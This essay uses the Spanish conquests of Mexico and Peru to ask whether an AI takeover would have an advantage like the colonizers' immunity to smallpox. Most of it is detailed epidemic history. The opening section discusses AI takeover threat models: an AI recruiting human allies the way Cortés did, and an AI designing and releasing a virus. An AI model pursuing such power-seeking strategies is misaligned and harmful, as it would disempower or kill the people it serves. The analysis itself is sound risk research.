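# Whether an AI Takeover Would Have an Equivalent of the Colonizers' Disease Advantage

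## The question and what disease did for European colonizers

In the early sixteenth century, small Spanish expeditions overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec in Mexico and the Inca in the Andes. Epidemics new to the continent, including smallpox, were killing the defenders and largely sparing the Spaniards. Some people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence treat these conquests as evidence that an AI system with few resources of its own could take control of the world. How well that evidence applies to AI depends on what disease did for the conquerors and whether anything would do the same for an AI.

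Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues from three conquests that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, and that a small AI might therefore do the same in "mildly favorable circumstances". Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within about two years had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at their first meeting and then ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, carried out a plan between 1506 and 1513 to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean. All three men commanded a tiny share of the resources of the states they attacked. Their technology and diplomacy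 were better than their opponents', though in Kokotajlo's judgment not by much. They began with little knowledge of the places they invaded, and they fought their own countrymen along the way (Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him).

*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk by Kokotajlo, challenges the argument that an AI would need something like god-like intelligence or technology to take over. According to that argument, a new AI would probably start in a laboratory with very little money, and to win it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. Cortés and Pizarro had no god-like intelligence or technology. They started small and recruited allies as they went, with each victory bringing more for the next fight. An AI that worked in the same way would not need an army of robots, because people who took its advice could do the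 fighting. Kokotajlo is not a historian and presents the cases as suggestive, not as proof of anything about AI.

An AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power, from two other ways people might lose power because of AI: a group of humans could use AI to rule everyone else, or AI could make the world too complicated for anyone to steer. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization, which is the loss that matters most in this literature. Extinction would cause disenfranchisement, but people could also survive and have no say in those decisions. The conquests of Mexico and the Andes were more like this than like extinction,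 since the peoples there survived under foreign rule.

"Loss of control" is a broader term than "takeover". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) applies it to scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely this is. It finds early signs of the relevant capabilities in existing systems, but not at the level that loss of control would require. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI caused enough disruption. That would be a disaster without a takeover, as if an epidemic had emptied Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with no invaders nearby to conquer it.

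### Why the Spaniards were safe

A person who survives smallpox is normally immune to it afterwards. In *Virgin Soils Revisited*, the historian David Jones (2003) explains that the body produces millions of lymphocytes, white blood cells that recognize invaders. Random rearrangements of their genes give each one a different receptor or antibody, so together they can recognize nearly any microbe. The immune response to a new virus is slow, and the patient may die before it takes effect. If the same virus returns, the response is much faster and can prevent symptoms altogether.

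This protection is acquired immunity, which a person gains by surviving an infection or, today, by vaccination. Children do not inherit it, though mothers pass on some short-lived antibodies through the placenta and breast milk. Inherited resistance, by contrast, comes from genes that make a person less likely to catch a disease or die of it, as the sickle-cell trait does for malaria. These genes spread through a population over many generations because their carriers leave more descendants.

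In early modern Europe, smallpox and measles circulated constantly, so most people caught them in infancy or childhood. This was the best age to catch them because many viral infections are milder in children, infants still had some of their mothers' antibodies, and parents could nurse the sick. Most children survived and grew up immune. *Epidemias e colapso demográfico no México e nos Andes do século XVI* (Waizbort and Porto, 2018) summarizes the historian William McNeill's argument that almost all the Spaniards who crossed the Atlantic had become immune in this way. They had gone through these illnesses years earlier, for reasons unrelated to conquest.

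Iceland's history is close to a test of whether European ancestry alone protected people from smallpox. Its population was too small to keep the disease in circulation, so a generation could grow up without being exposed to it. When smallpox returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 of roughly 50,000 people in a single year. Jones also doubts that Europeans had time to evolve a large advantage by 1500, since smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century. The immunologist Francis Black found that isolated peoples of the Amazon mount normal immune responses to measles and to a range of vaccines.

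None of this rules out some inherited difference. Jones thinks the question will never be settled, because Europeans and Indigenous Americans had been mixing for five centuries before anyone could study them properly. But acquired immunity is enough to explain why a Spanish soldier could stay healthy in a smallpox epidemic that was killing the people around him. The Spaniards had much less of an advantage against some of the other diseases that killed Indigenous Americans. Influenza changes its surface over time and can infect the same person again, and most bacterial diseases leave survivors with little protection.

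### Crosby's thesis and the case against it

The historian Alfred Crosby used these facts to explain the conquest. In *The Columbian Exchange* (1972), as Waizbort and Porto recount, he reviewed the usual explanations for the Spanish victories: steel weapons against stone ones, guns, horses, divisions among the Indigenous peoples, and prophecies of returning gods. He then asked why the defenders did not do far better once they had learned that the invaders were men, obtained horses and guns, and worked out new tactics, and he concluded that the reason was disease. In 1976 he named such outbreaks virgin-soil epidemics, which he described as striking people who have had no previous contact with a disease and are therefore "immunologically almost defenseless".

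A virgin-soil epidemic is an outbreak in a population with no living memory of the disease and no acquired immunity to it. Iceland's 1707 epidemic was one, or very close to one. Such an outbreak does more harm than the same virus does where it is common, and biology is only part of the reason. Everyone can fall ill at once, leaving too few healthy people to nurse the sick or tend the crops. Smallpox and measles also tend to be more severe in adults, whom the rest of society depends on.

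The death toll is uncertain but enormous on any estimate. McNeill put the population of Mexico at 25 to 30 million before the conquest and about 3 million in 1568. Other scholars start from much lower figures, and estimates for the whole hemisphere before contact range from 8 million to 112 million.

Critics of the thesis mostly accept the deaths but argue that war, forced labor and hunger made the epidemics far deadlier than the viruses would have been alone. Waizbort's *O debate inesgotável* (2019) surveys historians who reject disease as a sufficient explanation, among them Carlos Sempat Assadourian, who stressed the labor that Spain forced on Indigenous people in its gold and silver mines. Hunger's link to disease is the best understood. A malnourished body fights infection badly, and infection worsens malnutrition by suppressing appetite while raising the need for food. A village that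 missed a planting because of one epidemic was weaker when the next arrived. The thesis also faces a moral objection. Bunk's *The Empire of All Maladies* reports that Indigenous scholars have long contested a story in which microbes are blamed for centuries of warfare and theft.

Jones's best evidence is the unevenness of the losses. On the Peruvian coast about 58 people died for each one who survived, while in the Peruvian highlands the ratio was 3.4 to 1. The region of Huamanga lost only 20 percent of its people between 1532 and 1570. If lack of immunity alone explained the deaths, the losses should have been much more even. Altitude accounts for some of the variation, so climate and local parasites probably explain part of what Jones attributes to social conditions. Europeans died at similar rates when conditions were bad enough. Smallpox killed nearly 40 percent of the Union soldiers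 who caught it in the American Civil War. Crosby himself had named malnutrition and the chaos of colonization as causes, and Jones mainly criticizes later writers who reduced the theory to "no immunity".

The objection is a good one, but it applies more to the long population collapse than to the conquests. A yearly decline of 2 or 3 percent, from a slight excess of deaths over births, can remove around 90 percent of a population in a century, but it would hardly weaken an army in a two-year campaign. Nor could Spanish mines have helped Cortés take Tenochtitlan, because Spain could send the city's people to the mines only after he had taken it. War and hunger, however, were present from the start and did contribute. The comparison with AI depends on who was sick, and who was in command, during the months when the outcome was undecided.

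### The epidemic asymmetry

An epidemic asymmetry is a disease that badly harms one side of a conflict and largely spares the other. The Spaniards had an especially favorable version, defined by five conditions.

1. The defenders are susceptible. When smallpox first reached an Indigenous town, young and old alike could catch it.
2. The attackers are largely immune. Most Spanish adults had already had smallpox as children.
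3. The harm costs the attackers no plan or effort. Disease spread along Indigenous trade routes and moved faster than the conquistadors did.
4. It comes before or during the contest. Smallpox swept through Mexico between Cortés's flight from Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520 and the final assault that began in May 1521.
5. It damages leadership and coordination as well as numbers. In Fiji in 1875, measles passed from the royal family to regional and local chiefs through the same conferences that brought them news of a treaty with Britain.

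Even in the Spanish case the fit is imperfect, because the second condition held for the Spaniards but not for the people who did most of their fighting. Kokotajlo puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98 percent, and smallpox killed many on all sides. At the final assault, about a thousand Spaniards fought alongside at least 80,000 local allies, who had no more immunity than the Aztecs. The disease therefore weakened everybody except a small group within one of the armies, which may have mattered as much for who ruled Mexico afterwards as for who took the city. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too.

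The argument over Crosby also complicates the third condition. If Spanish warfare made the epidemics worse, then Spanish effort contributed to the harm. But the Spaniards were fighting that war anyway, and the extra deaths from disease were a by-product.

Timing can determine whether the other conditions matter. Jones imagines Chinese explorers carrying Eurasian diseases to the Americas in the 1420s. The people there would have had the same lack of immunity, but the survivors would have had two generations to recover before the Spaniards arrived. In reality, the Aztecs had only months. American Heritage recounts that an Aztec counterattack had killed most of the Spaniards in Tenochtitlan. The epidemic struck while Cortés was rebuilding his forces.

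An epidemic asymmetry is easy to confuse with a background crisis, which is a disaster, war or epidemic that weakens the defenders for reasons unconnected with the attacker. A background crisis can help any attacker, while an asymmetry favors a particular attacker because of what that attacker is, so we can tell them apart by imagining a different attacker. The Inca empire was in the middle of a civil war when Pizarro arrived, and a neighboring Andean army of the same strength could have exploited that war at least as well as he did. That army could not have exploited smallpox in the same way, because its own soldiers would have caught it. For an AI, one obvious candidate for an asymmetry is that it has no body to infect.

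A deliberate weapon differs on the third condition. If an AI designed a virus, had it made and released it on a chosen date, the effect might look exactly like 1520, with humans dying and the AI unharmed. But the AI would have needed the skill to design the virus, the means to produce it and the ability to keep the work secret. Kokotajlo's argument is about how small an attacker's advantage can be, and an attacker that can do all this already has a large one. The Spaniards benefited from smallpox just by arriving, with no knowledge of virology, and a full equivalent would have to require as little skill and effort from an AI.

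### Two questions with separate answers

One question is whether an AI would have anything like this advantage. If so, takeover looks easier than it otherwise would. A separate question is whether the European conquests depended on disease. If they did, they are weaker evidence that a small force can win without such help. Showing that smallpox was decisive in 1521 answers only the second question, though people often treat it as settling what to expect from an AI.

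A little probability makes the relation clear. Let $S$ be the event that a small force succeeds, and let $A$ be the presence of an epidemic asymmetry or an equivalent. Then

$$P(S) = P(A)\,P(S \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(S \mid \neg A).$$

The chance that an AI would have the advantage, $P(A)$, is separate from the difference that disease made in the past, which is the gap between the chance of success with the advantage, $P(S \mid A)$, and without it, $P(S \mid \neg A)$. For illustration, if a small force wins 30 percent of the time with the advantage and 5 percent without it, an AI with a 10 percent chance of having an equivalent would succeed 7.5 percent of the time, and one with a 90 percent chance would succeed 27.5 percent of the time. Disease was decisive for the conquistadors in both cases, but in the second the conquests are still a fair guide to the AI's chances. If disease instead made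 no difference, and a small force wins 30 percent of the time with or without it, the AI's chance is 30 percent whatever the value of $P(A)$.

The colonial precedents lose most of their force only if disease was decisive then and nothing would replace it now. Someone who believes smallpox won Mexico for Cortés can still take the precedent seriously if they expect an AI to have an equivalent, as can someone who sees no equivalent but thinks Cortés would have won anyway. A modern equivalent might do far more or far less damage than smallpox did, in which case the advantage disease gave the colonizers would be a poor measure of the advantage an AI would gain.

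We cannot reliably estimate either probability from history. The historian Matthew Restall, whose account Waizbort draws on, attributes most of the outcome of the Spanish conquest to disease, Indigenous disunity and Spanish swords, and two empires are too few cases to separate their effects. Of Kokotajlo's three commanders, only Afonso succeeded without the help of plague or civil war, so only his case is direct evidence of how a small force fares without the disease advantage. But he had more support from home than the other two, and he was trying to hold ports rather than rule the empires behind them.

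## Smallpox in Tenochtitlan in 1520

The Aztecs had already defeated Cortés once when smallpox reached their capital. When he returned to besiege the city, the epidemic there had been over for about five months. Any account of how the disease helped him has to be consistent with those dates.

### The order of events

Cortés anchored near Veracruz on April 22, 1519, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)*. On his way inland he fought Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four small kingdoms hostile to the Aztecs. The historian Ross Hassig judges in *Xicotencatl* that the Tlaxcalans were winning. They had killed almost a fifth of the Spaniards and wounded nearly all the rest when their rulers decided to make peace, partly because their own losses were high and partly because they saw that Spanish weapons could help them against the Aztecs. Tlaxcala became Cortés's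 most important ally in September 1519, seven months before smallpox reached Mexico.

In November Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps a quarter of a million people, as the guest of its ruler, Moctezuma. He later told the Spanish king that he had arrested Moctezuma within a week and governed through him for five months. The historian Camilla Townsend doubts this in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). Following the historian Francis Brooks, she points out that Cortés had men who could build ships but sent nobody news of his supposed triumph. The arrest more probably happened in April 1520, when a rival Spanish army landed and Cortés needed to look as if he controlled the country.

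Pánfilo de Narváez commanded that army, which the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a judge who sailed with the fleet, wrote to the king on August 30, 1520 that Indigenous people from Cuba had carried smallpox to the mainland, where it was doing great harm. Later chroniclers blamed an African slave in Narváez's party. Historians still disagree about who carried the disease, but agree that it arrived with this expedition in April or May 1520.

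Cortés hurried to the coast, defeated Narváez and took over his men. By the time he returned, Tenochtitlan was in revolt or close to it. Moctezuma died during the fighting, and on the night of June 30 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out along the causeways that joined the island to the shore. Townsend estimates that 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans died. Hassig counts more than 865 Spanish dead by the time the survivors reached Tlaxcala.

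Smallpox took from May to September to spread the 150 miles inland to Tlaxcala and neighboring Tepeaca, and it reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. Elders who had lived through the war told the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún and his Indigenous assistants that the epidemic lasted sixty days in the city and then moved on toward Chalco, in the southeast of the valley. Smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's successor, who had ruled for eighty days. Cortés set out from Tlaxcala on December 26 and was back in the Valley of Mexico by January 1521. He spent the next months winning over or subduing the towns around the lake, began the siege in May and took the city on August 13.

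Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan too late to explain the alliance with Tlaxcala, the Spaniards' entry into the capital or the arrest of Moctezuma. Cortés's defeat on the night of June 30 is good evidence that a healthy Tenochtitlan could beat him even after Narváez's men had joined him. He was at his weakest in July, two months or more before the epidemic reached the city, and in those weeks the Tlaxcalans decided to stand by him. If smallpox kept the Aztecs from attacking him in Tlaxcala, it did so in the autumn, when his army had already begun to recover.

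Few of the city's defenders can still have been sick when the siege began in May 1521, and those who had survived smallpox were immune to it. But the epidemic could still have affected the siege through the deaths it had caused and through what Cortés did while the city was recovering. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, one of his soldiers, remembered entering Texcoco, a city across the lake from the capital, without a fight in January, partly because many of its warriors were still too weak to resist.

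### How severe the epidemic was

Brooks also argued that the outbreak of 1520 was "a mild attack of smallpox, such as occurred in contemporary Europe", and that the tales of mass death came from one man, the Franciscan friar Toribio de Motolinía. Motolinía reached Mexico in 1524 and compared its sufferings to the ten plagues of Egypt. Brooks thought later chroniclers had copied him. He noted that Cortés, who was in Mexico during the outbreak, did not mention smallpox in his letter of October 30, 1520. Cortés first mentioned it in May 1522, when he reported the deaths of a Tlaxcalan ruler and several chiefs of Cholula.

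Robert McCaa replied to Brooks in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995). He was somewhat sympathetic to Brooks at first, but lost that sympathy as he read the sixteenth-century sources in Spanish and in Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Several of these sources cannot have relied on Motolinía. Judge Vázquez de Ayllón wrote four years before the friar arrived in Mexico. Peter Martyr, a chronicler in Spain who died in 1526, knew that Cuitláhuac had died of smallpox, a death Motolinía never mentions.

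Native annals are even harder to explain as copies of a friar's sermon. Annalists recorded only the most important events of each year, and before the Spaniards came they generally recorded a famine or pestilence only if it lasted a long time. In the annals of Cuauhtitlan, the seven famines and two epidemics of the century before 1520 all lasted more than a year. Smallpox stayed only a couple of months in any one place, yet several annalists recorded it as the main event of 1520. The annalist of Tecamachalco, a town southeast of the valley, wrote of a "very frightful great smallpox" that year and did not mention the Spanish invasion.

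McCaa argues that Cortés barely mentioned smallpox because his letters were a legal defense. Cortés had disobeyed the governor of Cuba and wanted the king's approval. He gave smallpox about half a page out of some 250, at the point where he had to justify appointing native rulers without royal authority.

The sentence usually quoted from Motolinía, that more than half the people died "in most provinces", comes from the *Historia* that carries his name. Somebody else, probably in Spain, hastily abridged that book from his earlier *Memoriales*, which says more moderately that half died in some provinces and a little less in others. The abridger also cut a passage in which Motolinía listed how the Mexican plagues differed from the Egyptian ones. That passage weakens the charge that he was forcing events into a biblical pattern.

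McCaa estimates that smallpox killed between a tenth and a half of the population, with the truth "perhaps near the mid-point", or around 30 percent. That is well above any toll smallpox took in Europe at the time. His reasoning rests partly on how many people were susceptible. Smallpox struck Seville in 1393, 1407 and 1420, so the people susceptible to each new outbreak were mostly children born since the last one. In Mexico everybody was susceptible. If children make up a third of a population and the disease kills the same fraction of those exposed to it, an outbreak that can reach everyone will kill three times as many people as one confined to children. McCaa treats this threefold difference as a minimum, since adults in Mexico also died for lack of care.

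The most useful witness is Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, a conquistador who testified in the early 1540s that measles and smallpox had killed "more than one-fourth" of the Indigenous people in the land. He said this had hastened the end of the fighting by killing many warriors, lords and captains whom the Spaniards would otherwise have had to fight. He was asking the Crown to reward him for his part in the siege, so he had little to gain from giving disease some of the credit, though he did see the hand of God in it. However, he was recalling events from twenty years earlier, and nobody had counted the dead.

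The same goes for the figures for the city alone. PBS's *How Smallpox Devastated the Aztecs* puts the loss in Tenochtitlan at 40 percent in a single year, while *Demographic catastrophe and its causes*, an outline of research on smallpox in Latin America, gives a range of a fifth to a half. Brooks was right to distrust the highest figures, which specialists had discounted long before him, but his claim that the outbreak was mild requires too many independent writers to have made the same mistake. One point in his favor, which McCaa mentions briefly, is that the smallpox of sixteenth-century Europe seems to have been a fairly mild strain. If so, most of the difference in mortality between Spain and Mexico came from who caught it and what happened to them while they were ill.

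### Nursing and food

A person with severe smallpox cannot fetch water or cook. The elders who spoke to Sahagún's assistants described people who could not turn over in bed or raise their heads, and said that many had starved because "no one took care of others any longer". Motolinía likewise wrote that everyone had fallen ill at once, so there was nobody to make bread, and that in places whole households died.

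No treatment of the time could cure smallpox, but nursing kept patients alive while their immune systems fought the virus. McCaa illustrates the effect with an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99, which the historian Richard Frost had re-examined. Of 421 infected Hopi who accepted care, 24 died, or about 6 percent. In a settlement about half that size that declined care, 163 people died, or about 74 percent. This was not a controlled experiment, and the people who refused care may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their survival. The gap is so large that care may not account for all of it. But even if nursing explains only half of the difference, its absence could make an epidemic much deadlier.

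The epidemic in Tenochtitlan was worse because nobody there had seen smallpox before or knew how to manage it. In later outbreaks, survivors could nurse the sick, and people had learned better methods of care. Spaniards already knew the basics. A Spanish medical manual from before 1431 recommended barley water, chicken broth, fruit, and frequent washing of the eyes to prevent blindness. It is unknown whether Cortés's men did any of this for the Tlaxcalans. They did none of it for the Aztecs, because no living Spaniards remained in the city by then.

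McCaa also reports a biological suggestion from the viral epidemiologist Francis Black. Measles tends to be worse when caught from a relative than from a stranger, perhaps because the virus has adapted to a similar immune system. Indigenous Americans were genetically much more alike than Europeans or Africans, so a virus spreading through a crowded household or a whole town might have met little genetic variety to slow it down. The field evidence is for measles, and nobody has shown that smallpox behaved the same way.

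### Dead rulers and their successors

The Nahuatl annals place Cuitláhuac's death at the end of the month of Quecholli, in late November or early December 1520. His forces had nearly destroyed the Spaniards in June, and he had spent the months since trying to unite the other native states against them. Several native writers name pustules or smallpox as the cause of his death, and one picture shows his wrapped corpse ringed with small globes, the sign for the disease, though Brooks held that the sources give no cause.

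His death did more damage than the loss of one good general. The Aztec empire was a network of subject towns that paid tribute under threat of force, and a new ruler was expected to show that the threat was still real by raiding some of them early in his reign. Cuauhtémoc, the young man who succeeded Cuitláhuac, had no chance to do so. Cortés was back in the valley within weeks and began detaching the subject towns one at a time, often by negotiation. Each town had to guess which side would be able to punish it later, and the Aztecs had now lost two rulers in about five months. (Moctezuma's death had nothing to do with smallpox.)

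Smallpox killed rulers of other towns too. The Indigenous historian Chimalpahin recorded that in the province of Chalco it killed two lords who had each governed for more than thirty years, along with an adviser and a son. Sahagún wrote that many leaders and veteran soldiers died in the capital.

The deaths of local rulers let Cortés influence who succeeded them. He told the king that "many chieftains were dying" and that the people wanted him to choose their replacements. We should discount his claim about what the people wanted, because he was defending a power he had no right to use. But Díaz also remembered Cortés naming new leaders in Tlaxcala. Cortés was a plausible person to settle a disputed succession because he was healthy, had an army, and belonged to none of the local families. A ruler who owed his position to Cortés then had a reason to want the Spaniards to win.

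### The allies who fought and died

Many of the dead were on Cortés's side. Smallpox reached Tlaxcala before Tenochtitlan. Ramírez (2024) notes in *Conquest and the Aztecs*, a review of Stefan Rinke's recent history of the war, that Indigenous allies made up as much as 99 percent of the force under Spanish direction by the time of the siege.

Smallpox also killed Maxixcatzin, ruler of one of Tlaxcala's four kingdoms, and his death could have lost Cortés the war. Hassig dates it to December 1520. Maxixcatzin had favored the Spaniards from the beginning. When they returned to Tlaxcala weakened in July 1520, and the Aztecs were urging every native state to turn on them, he argued successfully for keeping the alliance. His heir was a boy of twelve or thirteen, whose succession Cortés confirmed.

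Hassig thinks Maxixcatzin's death from smallpox seriously threatened the whole campaign. Maxixcatzin had competed over Tlaxcalan policy with the family of Xicotencatl the Younger, the general who had fought Cortés in 1519 and had spoken against taking him back in 1520. With a child in Maxixcatzin's place, the general's family was the strongest power in Tlaxcala, just as Tlaxcalan workers were cutting the timber for the boats Cortés needed on the lake. Cortés waited until the boats were ready and most of the Tlaxcalan army had joined him in the valley. Then he hanged Xicotencatl, officially for desertion. Hassig finds the charge hard to believe and thinks Cortés was removing a rival while he could. If that is right, smallpox had caused Cortés a political problem about as dangerous as the one it caused the Aztecs, and he was lucky that Maxixcatzin died five months after the crucial vote rather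 than before it.

### Whether the city would have fallen anyway

Townsend argues that disease weakened the Aztecs and Cortés's allies alike and so did not determine the result. This is hard to fault as a point about numbers. If 1,000 Spaniards and 99,000 allies faced 100,000 defenders, and smallpox killed a quarter of the Indigenous people on each side, the attackers would have 75,250 people left and the defenders 75,000, so Spanish immunity would have changed the ratio of attackers to defenders by a third of one percent.

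But the Spaniards mattered more than their numbers suggest. Hassig explains that Mesoamerican armies fought in formation and tried to break the enemy's line, which was very difficult when both sides had the same weapons. Spanish horsemen and guns could open a gap for thousands of allied warriors to enter. Smallpox spared the Spaniards, whom Cortés could not have replaced in Mexico. The deaths of leaders did not affect both sides equally either, because the Aztecs had to hold an empire together by fear, while Cortés only had to offer its subjects a way out.

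Townsend also argues that technology, above all ships, made Spanish victory inevitable. Seven ships brought men and supplies to the coast in mid-1520, and three more came in early 1521. When Cortés paraded his troops on April 28, 1521, he had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, about 700 foot soldiers and 18 cannons, a stronger Spanish force than he had first brought to Mexico. If he had failed, another expedition would have followed.

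This argument is persuasive about Spain but much less so about Cortés. A conquest that succeeds on the third or fourth expedition is the work of a large state with secure overseas bases, not of a small band winning against the odds.

 

Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, emphasizes politics, describing the war as less a Spanish victory than a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024) reviews books by historians, many of whom take a similar view and are wary of explaining the outcome by technology and disease. Rinke, for example, treats the fall of the city as the climax of a larger Mesoamerican war. Cortés also benefited from people who never fought for him. According to Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, hundreds of thousands failed to come to the Aztecs' defense, which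 kept the Aztecs from making full use of their numbers.

Restall gives disease a larger part. In a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he argues that expeditions like this one would very probably have failed had any one of disease, native disunity or steel swords been missing. Swords let the Spaniards hold out until their allies could save them, while epidemics disrupted the defense. He adds that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, among them early attempts on Yucatán and the mountains of Oaxaca. These failures are a good reason not to treat Cortés as typical, but they could have had many causes, so they don't show how much disease mattered.

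The siege was close enough for smallpox to have mattered. On June 30, 1521, the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards on a causeway, and many of Cortés's allies went home. In Townsend's account, they came back after another ship brought powder and crossbows. Without smallpox, with Cuitláhuac alive and the empire's subject towns still afraid of him, a reverse like that might have defeated Cortés. But Cortés would also have had more allies, and Maxixcatzin to keep them loyal. Most likely, smallpox made the victory of 1521 quicker and more probable, and Cortés might have won without it but had no chance without his allies. Even Townsend, who rates Spanish technology highly, accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed on their own.

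### The five conditions in Mexico

The defenders were as susceptible as a population can be. Even Brooks accepted that smallpox had never reached central Mexico before 1520.

Among the attackers, only the small Spanish minority was largely immune. One Spanish writer of the period thought it remarkable that a man he knew had not caught smallpox until after he was twenty.

The epidemic did its harm without any effort from Cortés. He did not know the disease was coming, and it arrived with an expedition sent to arrest him. Benefiting from it did take effort, because he had to be on hand when rulers died, know which heirs to support, and deal with the trouble that Maxixcatzin's death caused him in Tlaxcala.

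The outbreak's timing was good for Cortés. An outbreak in the capital during the siege might have been better or worse for him, because it would have sickened the defenders but also tens of thousands of his allies in crowded camps around the lake. Instead, both sides had several months to recover, and the Spaniards used theirs to bring in horses and gunpowder from overseas.

Smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, but the evidence on how many other leaders it killed is mixed. Motolinía wrote that smallpox mainly killed the poor and children, and that the siege killed the lords. Vázquez de Tapia remembered many dead lords and captains. Both accounts can be true if the epidemic killed people of every rank and most people were poor. The political damage would then have come from fairly few deaths, some of them on Cortés's side.

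## Epidemics in the Andes before Pizarro

Historians often describe the fall of the Inca empire much like the fall of Tenochtitlan. Lovell (2020), in *Columbus and COVID-19*, gives the usual account. Smallpox entered what is now Ecuador by 1524, several years ahead of the Spaniards, and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two other sons, Atahualpa and Huascar, then fought over the throne, and the chaos helped Pizarro to victory. This account makes five claims:

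1. An epidemic struck the empire before Pizarro invaded it.
2. The disease came from the Old World.
3. It killed Huayna Capac and his heir.
4. Their deaths caused the civil war.
5. The civil war let 168 Spaniards succeed.

The whole account can be doubtful even if each claim is likely. If each of the five claims had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent. The disease's origin is a separate question, because a local disease could also have killed an emperor and started a war. But the Spaniards could have had a special immunity only to a disease from the Old World.

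### What the chroniclers wrote

Nobody who saw the epidemic or the emperor's death left a written account. The Incas kept records on knotted cords called quipus, many of which have probably not survived, according to *Telltale DNA*, an article from the infectious-disease research center CIDRAP. Our accounts come mostly from what Quechua-speaking survivors and their descendants told Spanish writers years or decades later.

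In 1894 the Peruvian scholar Pablo Patrón compared these accounts in *La enfermedad mortal de Huayna Cápac*. He reports that a Spanish inquiry, which he dates to 1540–41, blamed smallpox, as did the chronicler Pedro de Cieza de León, who put the dead at more than 200,000. Another chronicler, Santa Cruz Pachacuti, wrote of measles that covered faces with scabs and killed a general and many captains within two days. In his version, the emperor shut himself in a stone house and died there. Two writers mentioned no rash; Cabello Balboa described a deadly fever, and Garcilaso de la Vega, the son of an Inca princess, described a chill that came on after the emperor bathed in a lake. Some of the agreement among the other writers is weak evidence, because at least one of them, Herrera, was abridging Cieza.

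In *Why Blame Smallpox?*, McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez call the documentary evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". They contrast the many sources for Cuitláhuac's death in Mexico with the brief references in chronicles for Peru, few of which state clearly that Huayna Capac died of smallpox. McCaa had defended the severity of the Mexican smallpox epidemic against Brooks, so he does not doubt smallpox by habit.

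*The Great Andean Epidemic of 1524-5* (Kiracofe and Marr, 2002) shows that historians became more certain the epidemic was smallpox without finding new evidence. In 1951 the medical historian Juan Lastres leaned toward smallpox but wrote that the diagnosis wavered between smallpox and typhus. Henry Dobyns in 1963 and Noble David Cook in 1981 drew on Lastres but stated as fact that the disease was smallpox. Even Crosby wrote in 1967 that the evidence for this epidemic was entirely hearsay and that smallpox was "the best guess". By 1993 *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples*, a British Academy paper, listed the arrival of smallpox before Pizarro among the well-documented cases, citing Dobyns.

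There was probably an epidemic of some kind, since most chroniclers mention one. The emperor and his heir, Ninan Cuyochi, also died close together, which would be quite a coincidence without an infection. I give the timing of their deaths more weight than any secondhand description of spots.

The date of the emperor's death is also uncertain, with estimates from 1524 to 1528. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* puts it in the spring of 1528, after Spanish scouts had visited the port of Tumbes and runners had set out from there to him. Two of Patrón's chroniclers likewise place the first news of Spaniards shortly before the epidemic. Pizarro's own scouting voyages could have brought an Old World disease that killed Huayna Capac in 1528, but one that killed him in 1524 must have traveled far ahead of the Spaniards.

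### Smallpox or a local disease

Smallpox had time to reach the Andes by land. *Rhetorical exaggeration vs. evidence* estimates that it spread 300 miles in three to five months in Mexico. At that pace, it could have crossed the roughly 2,000 miles from Mexico City to Quito in two or three years. But the virus needs a new person to infect every few weeks, so an outbreak could easily have died out in thinly settled forest along the way. Lovell thinks Panama is the most likely starting point because Spanish expeditions set out from there. The historian Woodrow Borah preferred a route from the Río de la Plata, far to the southeast, because the recorded outbreaks moved from south to north.

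Patrón rejected smallpox as the cause of the emperor's death, arguing that it did not break out in the Inca empire until 1533. That argument is weak, because Spaniards were not there to record an outbreak until about then. He proposed bartonellosis instead, an idea that Kiracofe and Marr revived a century later.

Bartonellosis is a bacterial disease native to the Andes, and sand flies probably carry it from person to person. *Oroya Fever and Verruga Peruana* cites 2,000-year-old pottery that shows its typical skin lesions. The bacteria first destroy red blood cells, causing fever and severe anemia. Weeks or months later, the patient may break out in blood-filled warts. Without treatment, the first phase kills 44 to 88 percent of patients, according to the review *Bartonella bacilliformis*.

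Part of the case for bartonellosis is linguistic. Quechua speakers used the same word, *muru*, which roughly means something spotted or seed-like, for both smallpox and measles. A Spaniard who heard it would have thought of the spotted diseases he knew. Spaniards misidentified even their own illnesses. In 1531 disease struck Pizarro's expedition on the coast of Ecuador and killed as many as 60 men, a quarter of the party. One Spanish writer called it "a certain kind of smallpox", but an eyewitness described warts full of blood, and most adult Spaniards were immune to smallpox. Kiracofe and Marr report that medical historians now generally accept bartonellosis as the cause.

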